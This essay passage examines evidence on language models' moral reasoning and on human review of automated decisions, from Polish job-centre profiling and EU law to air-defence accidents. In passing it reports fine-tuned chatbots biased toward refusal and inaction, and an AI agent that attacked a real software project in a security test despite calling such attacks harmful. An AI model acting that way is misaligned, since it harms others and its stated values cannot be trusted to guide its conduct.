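Language models do well when people judge their moral advice without knowing where it came from. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of style, had it answer the same letters, and recruited 187 people to judge the advice: 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 18 experts (academics and clergy).

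Some participants rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale, and their ratings did not differ significantly between Appiah and GPT-4. Others saw both replies and picked the more useful one, choosing GPT-4's in 57% of cases overall. The experts chose it in 55.5%, but there were too few of them to rule out no preference or a preference for Appiah.

A second experiment, with 642 people, measured reluctance to take ethical advice from a machine. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred to hear from a human expert. When people saw the human and machine replies with their sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's, and without labels 46.3% did. The reluctance shrank when people could read the advice, so much of it seems to come from what they expect of a machine.

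Useful advice may still be wrong, and fluent writing can make weak reasoning look strong. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes the second criticism of an earlier experiment that compared ChatGPT-4's answers to moral questions with undergraduates' answers. The criticism applies less to Meincke and colleagues, who had GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style, but they also measured readers' opinions of the advice.

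A more demanding method is to check the reasoning against a list of points that a good answer should cover. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues had 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, write such lists for morally ambiguous cases. The models' answers typically covered only around 60 to 75% of the points.

Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists while the models had written open-ended answers. They therefore asked models to write lists for 100 of the cases. According to another AI model acting as judge, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a further comparison of 11 models, also judged by an AI model, the philosophers' lists missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models' lists missed of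 the philosophers'.

These results are strong evidence against the first meaning of "cannot comprehend", since the models identified most of what the philosophers thought relevant. They are weaker evidence of moral understanding. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the points, only slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended answers scored far lower. When such different models get nearly the same result, the test may mostly measure how easy it is to produce a long list of considerations. A judge also has to decide which considerations matter most in a particular case, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a list does not show this ability.

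In a standard moral dilemma, the writer has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Kilov and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, therefore used new scenarios to compare how well six models, lay people and philosophers notice such facts for themselves. The models generally did better than the lay people on standard dilemmas, but several did significantly worse on the new scenarios. Court files are more like the new scenarios, because nobody has marked in advance which facts matter morally.

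### How far the answers shift with the wording

Someone who understands why an act is wrong should give the same answer when only the wording of the question changes, but language models often do not. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas, along with problems about cooperation. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the results with the example of someone who is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A typical model contradicts itself by answering no both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

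Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models showed this bias towards "no" but people did not. The models were also more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. The researchers found both tendencies in a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training. The bias therefore probably came from efforts to make the model behave well.

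Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, separated a preference for inaction from a preference about the outcome. In one of their 218 scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. They asked each model about two versions:

| Situation | Question | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting for instructions | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | The deer goes on suffering |
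| The friend is about to kill the deer | Will you stop your friend? | The deer dies quickly |

A model that favors the deer's death will answer yes and then no, and one that favors its survival will answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times leaves things as they are, whatever happens to the deer. Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of scenarios. The average rate was 30% on the scenarios Lee and colleagues had selected, on which moral theories disagree, and about 12% on those they had left out. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but made the opposite mistake in 23% of scenarios, intervening in both versions.

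Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced its preference for inaction on average, while asking it to answer first and then argue against its answer strengthened that preference. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has answered in favour of inaction, its further reasoning may only rationalise that answer.

Other irrelevant changes affect the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change them. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added emotionally charged material that had no bearing on the question, which in some cases shifted models' judgments by 30% or more.

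*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models weigh values against each other. Wasson and colleagues showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of physical harm, and asked which was worse. Each model went through 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity with the options in two orders. If a model judged cruelty worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than theft, and theft worse than cruelty, it could not have reached those judgments by applying a ranking, because no ranking fits all three.

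Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 (60%) fitted a single ranking by a loose test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. Only eight (13%) did so when Wasson and colleagues required nine times out of ten. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong, but second from the bottom when the options were reversed. Averaging each model's answers hid this instability, and four of the five models appeared to have a stable and rather human set of values, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom.

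The experiments partly support Weizenbaum, since a judge who changed her ruling because the clerk read out the options in reverse would be deciding on a basis nobody should accept. But they do not support his "always and necessarily", because the rates differ greatly between models and GPT-5.2 was much steadier than the others. People's moral choices also change with framing and order, though less than the models' did in Cheung and colleagues' experiments. Wasson and colleagues recorded the models' answers before any reasoning, which may have made the answers less stable. Newer models have since overtaken all those studied, so the figures may not describe the best systems now in use.

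The experiments also show a gap in Moor's advice. Someone might find a model's reasons for leaving the deer alone excellent, and would notice the problem only after reversing the question. Good reasons show competence only if they influenced the choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, warns that outputs alone may give a systematically misleading picture of what a model can do. A model's stated view may not guide its conduct either. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent attacked a real software project, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful.

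Even if a model has a good record on familiar cases, the same doubt remains about unfamiliar ones. Haas and colleagues write that moral competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", in a passage quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Before a hospital lets a model allocate organs, for example, it would want to know how the model will treat patients unlike any in the tests.

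### What remains if the second step fails

Current models can pick out most of the morally relevant facts, at least in cases written as moral dilemmas. They show moral understanding unevenly, and may or may not feel anything. The second step of the argument is therefore partly right about them, but may not remain so, since further training could make their judgments steadier. If that step fails, defenders of human control can no longer claim that people always see something in a decision that a computer cannot. A person's right to overrule a computer would then depend on which of them decides better, and in some fields that could be the computer.

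Accountability does not depend on the second step in the same way. Alrawashdeh is concerned that a person harmed by a computer cannot say "you have wronged me" to anyone, because a computer is no more capable of wronging a person than a heart attack is. She says explicitly that the problem is not that computers will make morally worse decisions. She argues from the computer's lack of moral understanding, but someone would still need to answer for the harm if a computer understood perfectly, as long as nobody could sue it, punish it or expect it to put things right.

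Pope Leo XIV gave a similar reason when he spoke to AI scientists on October 30, 2026. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026) reports him saying that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice are missing, especially international ones. His warning about personhood applies however well machines reason. If the law treated a bank's loan program as a person, the student could sue the program, and the bank might argue that it was no longer to blame.

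Consent is a separate reason, because even a model that ranked values consistently would apply one ranking to people who disagree about them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments how to give doctors ethical advice. It needed a definite answer to every training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict what one ethicist would say, and a patient might reasonably ask who had chosen that ethicist. Moor's limit on goals fits this concern, because a computer that sets priorities among basic values does so for people who never agreed to those priorities.

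Both reasons support human control, but they do not require a person to look at every decision. Alrawashdeh describes a nurse who follows a hospital's guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue. The woman has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were at fault, the people who wrote them are responsible, although they never saw her. They could be responsible in the same way if a computer had applied the guidelines. Similarly, a legislature can settle the aims of sentencing years before a trial. Anyone who wants a person to approve each decision as well has to show that the person would catch the computer's mistakes.

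## Scores on people and the official who signs them off

When a program recommends and a person decides, nothing should happen until the person agrees. In principle, this is a strong form of control. Polish job centres worked this way between 2014 and 2019, when they used a program to help decide what support unemployed people could get. The labour ministry counted how often staff overruled the program.

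### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

The program sorted people into three "profiles of assistance" using 24 questions. The answers to eight of them, such as age, sex and education, were already in the job centre's computer. A counsellor chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists during an interview. The program gave each answer 0 to 8 points, with more points for people it treated as harder to employ. It added the points into two totals, one for how far the person was from being employable and the other for how ready they were to take a job. It then multiplied these totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries.

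The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. The shares below come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas:

| Profile | Who was in it | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | People likely to find work fairly quickly | Limited, but included money to start a business | 2–5% |
| Second | People who lacked skills or education but seemed promising | The widest range | About two thirds |
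| Third | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | Very little in practice | Around 30% |

According to its internal documents, the ministry adjusted the formula to divide the unemployed in a ratio of about 20 to 60 to 20, and later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. It did not design the formula to estimate anyone's chances of finding a job. It expected the second adjustment to reclassify more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. A woman could therefore move to a different profile although nothing about her had changed, and her counsellor could change her profile but not the formula.

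Counsellors rarely used even that power. The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once. Review can therefore have corrected mistakes in at most 0.58% of cases.

A low rate does not by itself show that reviewers were careless. If a program is right 99 times in 100, a careful reviewer should change about one result in a hundred. But the Polish staff did not rate their program that highly. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it.

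Counsellors had practical reasons for this reluctance. They had to type a justification only if they changed the result, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

They also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions, which left no time to consider whether the result made sense. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

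The count of changed profiles leaves out some of the staff's influence, because staff could affect the result before the program calculated it. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, but its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said that for homeless people she might tick "too much competition" if the problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was personal hygiene. Some staff made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

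Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers. Someone might be willing to commute three hours a day if the pay were good enough, but the form had no place for the condition, so the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as willingness.

The staff therefore had a good deal of power over the result, but used much of it where nobody could check. The ministry feared that unemployed people would game the system, so it advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from them during interviews. The people interviewed could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against their profile, so the staff's influence lacked the accountability that people usually want from human control.

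Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, went to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules, which the ministry had refused to publish. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. A counsellor who saw one person at a time would have struggled to notice this pattern, however carefully she considered each case.

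The Polish Commissioner for Human Rights then took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal. *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal* summarises the argument that the law allowed the use of personal data without adequate guarantees. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set out in statute what data the program could use, instead of leaving this to a minister. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The ruling concerned procedure, so parliament could have complied by listing the same data in a statute, without changing the five-minute interviews.

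### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to have a human intervene, give their view, and contest the decision.

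Because of the word "solely", an organisation could get around the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. To try to prevent this, the EU's data protection authorities state in their guidelines that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight has to be more than a token gesture.

A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. A woman identified as OQ had been unable to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also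 argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. **There must be a decision.** The regulation does not define the word, but it covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as those with legal effects. The court held that this is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
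2. **The decision must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced the score automatically from personal data, so the score met this condition.
3. **The effect must be legal or similarly significant.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

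The court concluded that producing a score is already a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a determining role, so it did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had looked at the application.

The CJEU supported this reading by noting that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR guarantees to people subject to automated decisions. The bank might have to give it but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company.

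In Moor's terms, the bank formally kept the power to decide but in practice had handed most of it to SCHUFA. The same would be true of the bank clerk with the "approve" and "refuse" program if the bank bought its scores from an agency and refused nearly everyone who scored badly. The agency would then have made a decision about the student, even though the clerk signed the letter. The student could ask the agency to explain its decision, but she might still not get the loan.

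The ruling depends heavily on how lenders behave. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding about refusals. The court set no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. An agency may also not know how its customers use its scores, so it could be making decisions without realising it.

Poland's profiles would be a strong candidate for solely automated processing under this test, since staff left more than 99% of them unchanged. But counsellors had entered most of the answers and sometimes influenced them, so a ministry could argue that the processing was not solely automated. Under that argument, entering the answers would count as human involvement even if the counsellor never considered whether the final profile was right.

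The CJEU held that such credit scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, and left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a provision of German data protection law validly authorised it.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 22 mainly determines when an automated decision needs a special justification. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further into what a human overseer must be able to do. It applies detailed rules to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit assessment. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

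- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

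These duties cover most of what human control requires. The first and third abilities concern knowledge, and the last two concern power. The list omits time, although an organisation that gives its overseers 20 seconds per question is arguably not supporting them. Awareness of automation bias also does little to protect against it if an overseer must clear the next case in four minutes. Poland's counsellors would formally have met the fourth requirement, because the software let them change any profile.

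No bank or employer has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, and the delay covers AI used in employment and credit assessment, among other fields. The new date for these systems is December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

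### Looser rules on automated decisions

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but has since replaced it with rules that took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A company can now automate significant decisions in more cases, provided that it tells people about them and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The law firm CMS notes that additional restrictions still apply to sensitive personal data, such as health data.

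This moves much of the human review from before the decision to after it. A rejected applicant has to realise that something may be wrong and ask for a person to review the decision. Reviewers will see fewer cases and may have more time for each, but they will not see the cases of applicants who never complain.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also addresses token reviewers, by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to a guide for employers published by the legal directory Chambers, involvement is meaningful only if the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. The Polish counsellors met both conditions, so their involvement might count as meaningful on this reading. The UK regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

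In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, among other changes. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Member states appear to have resisted. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise text on February 20, 2026, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the proposal to weaken Article 22. The EU has delayed its new duties on human oversight, and the UK has relaxed an existing restriction.

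### Whether reviewers correct errors

All these laws assume that having a person review a recommendation improves the decision. The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green tested that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by comparing 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. Some of the policies restricted decisions made without a person, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and often overrule it in the wrong cases.

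Results from a larger body of experiments are more mixed. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a reviewing official does.

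One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when someone else has done it badly. A weaker reviewer has more trouble telling the program's mistakes from correct results that look surprising. Current models are much more capable than the AI systems in these experiments. If the pattern still holds, a reviewer will become more likely to lower accuracy as systems improve, at least in tasks where the systems outperform people.

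But there are reasons to have a reviewer besides average accuracy. A bank might accept slightly worse decisions overall if its staff prevented a few disastrous ones, and the experiments mostly did not measure that. They also do not address whether someone should be answerable to the applicant.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied one kind of error, discrimination, by asking 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a program designed to be fair, some from a generic program that discriminated, and others decided without AI. If oversight works as a safeguard, participants should have been more willing to reject the discriminatory program's advice than the fair program's.

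In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, human overseers were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Its earlier summary (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The two findings are compatible, because people can reject much of the advice they receive and still fail to single out the bad advice.

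An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a program makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects one in five without being able to tell which are which:

| | Recommendations | Rejected by the reviewer | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 26 |

The reviewer does not approve everything the program recommends, but has raised the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 26. A regulator can therefore learn little about the quality of officials' review from how often they overrule a program. The regulator would need to know how often they overrule the program when it is wrong and how often when it is right.

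In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the fair program reduced gender bias, which human review of the discriminatory program had failed to do, but it did not reduce bias by nationality. Reviewers' choices also reflected their own preferences, about as much with an AI as without one. A reviewer who shares a program's prejudice is unlikely to see its recommendations as mistakes.

### Whether a reviewer protects the institution

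Green argues that people review badly, and that requiring human oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can promise that a person will catch the errors. When the reviewer misses one, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame the reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Poland shows how this could work. The ministry controlled the formula but could call its program advisory because counsellors had the final say. It introduced profiling without relieving the staff shortage. Counsellors also risked blame only for changing a profile, since a change left a record of their reasons, while accepting a bad profile meant only that they had followed the computer's recommendation.

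Article 22 may give institutions more reason to use a reviewer in name only. If a signature is enough to keep a decision from being "solely" automated, a bank benefits from it even if the person signing never catches a mistake. The SCHUFA ruling makes the signature less useful to the bank, because the court considered what determines the outcome.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. This puts the burden on the agency, which chooses the program and decides how many staff to employ. In Poland, auditors, courts and campaigners eventually applied similar scrutiny, but mostly after the program was in use.

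Defenders of review can reply that much of this evidence concerns people who had little chance of doing the job well. Someone with enough time, information from outside the program, and real authority to disagree might do much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, gives this reply some support. The paper is about a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a program that scored how likely a reported child was to be at risk. Because of a technical fault, the program sometimes showed them the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

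Unlike a clerk looking only at a score, the hotline workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. This makes independent information the best supported of the three conditions. It helps most with errors that conflict with what the reviewer can see, such as a miscalculated score. It will not help much against a prejudice that the reviewer shares, or a pattern that appears only across thousands of cases.

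Reviewers need the authority to change a result, but Poland's counsellors had it and seldom used it. Reviewers also seem to need some protection when they disagree. Allegheny staff needed approval to overrule a score but still overruled wrong ones, so paperwork alone probably does not explain the Polish figure. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, likewise attributes the quality of oversight to a combination of policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking.

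The effect of short interviews is harder to assess, because in Poland they coincided with the warnings, the written justifications and the fear of supervisors. The Polish figures cannot show how many more errors staff would have found in twenty minutes than in four, though it is hard to believe that anyone can consider a person's prospects properly in four. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that longer interviews would not have been enough if counsellors could not recognise a bad recommendation.

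The experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the reviewer should also be better than the program at some part of the task. A clerk who is no better than the program at predicting who will repay a loan may still have information it lacks, such as that the bank overlooks a missing credit history in students. An organisation can test whether its reviewers add anything by mixing cases with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

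Meeting these conditions would also use up much of the time a program is supposed to save. One Polish job centre interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which took roughly seven to eight hours in total. At half an hour each, the same interviews would take 30 to 35 hours. An office without that much time could carefully review only the cases in which the program would deny help, but then nobody would properly check the rest.

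## Patriot and Aegis, where an operator has seconds to overrule

The crew of an air-defence system may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire, compared with the five minutes or so that counsellors in Poland's job centres had for each person. Firing by mistake can kill people, and so can failing to fire. Official investigators have reconstructed several such mistakes, one of them almost second by second, so readers can compare what the crews believed with what they could have known.

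### How the system picks a target

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describe the usual sequence. A radar detects an object, and a computer follows it as a "track", working out its path and speed. The computer checks whether the track is in a zone where the system may attack. Many systems also send a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The computer uses information like this to classify the track, for example as a ballistic missile. If there are several threats, it ranks them by rules that people programmed beforehand. A launcher then fires an interceptor.

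Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who has worked with the Army's Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire unless the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, so an operator who freezes permits the launch. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

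The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, though people do not always use the terms this way. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot's manufacturer has described it as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override". But a person is on the loop if the system acts unless they override it.

Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Hawley and his colleagues found the mode's rules too "brittle" for this, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army then changed its position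 because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapons system that can track many targets at once. The crew, not Aegis, judged the airliner to be an enemy. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the ship's captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key himself.

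The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and comments by two of his superiors. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. An operator selected the aircraft on his screen and picked up a military identification (IFF) code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. But for almost 90 seconds, the area from which his device accepted replies stayed near the airport instead of moving with the aircraft, and the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the crew never questioned it.

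Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew reported afterwards:

| At about the time of launch | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Altitude | 12,950 feet and rising | 7,800 feet and falling |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was busy with the gunboats until the aircraft was about ten miles away. The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

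The large screens in front of Rogers showed the aircraft's position and speed but could not show its current altitude, which appeared only as a number on the small screens at individual consoles. Cummings (2006) points out in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that operators had to compare numbers taken at different times to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers left this to his air-warfare adviser. The adviser had the number directly in front of him but accepted what the sailors were calling out, saying "I had no reason to doubt them".

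By then the crew believed an F-14 was diving to attack. They had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack that weekend, and the aircraft did not answer their radio calls. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand.

The U.S. Department of Defense report attributes the mistake largely to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously make the evidence fit what they expect. Fogarty found no negligence and held that Iran shared responsibility because it let an airliner fly over a battle. Crist censured the adviser for not checking the altitude, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on the advice of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crist thought the false altitude might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given how little time was left.

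Fogarty also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis and not on what his crew told him.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later account by the Navy's chief historian, assigns blame differently. Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, a fact the Navy at first kept out of the published inquiry. Rogers was therefore partly responsible for how little time he had.

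Cox also argues that the report of a descending aircraft was true, but of a different aircraft. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet far away, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he received a correct answer about the wrong plane. Fogarty found no such mix-up, but his own timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 about two minutes before launch. At that point the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. If Cox is right, the design of Aegis deserves more of the blame than Fogarty gave it, because the system reused a number that the captain still had in mind.

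### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the two Patriot accidents of 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer's classification was wrong. On March 22 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

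Cummings gives a much shorter time, ten seconds, for Patriot operators to veto the computer's solution. The figures may measure different things, since a crew could watch a track for a minute and have only the last few seconds to stop a launch.

The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew did not know about. The British board listed several other contributory factors. The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. They had also learned in training to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". According to the Ministry of Defence, if the Patriot crew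 had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. On April 2, Hawley writes, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's radar searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

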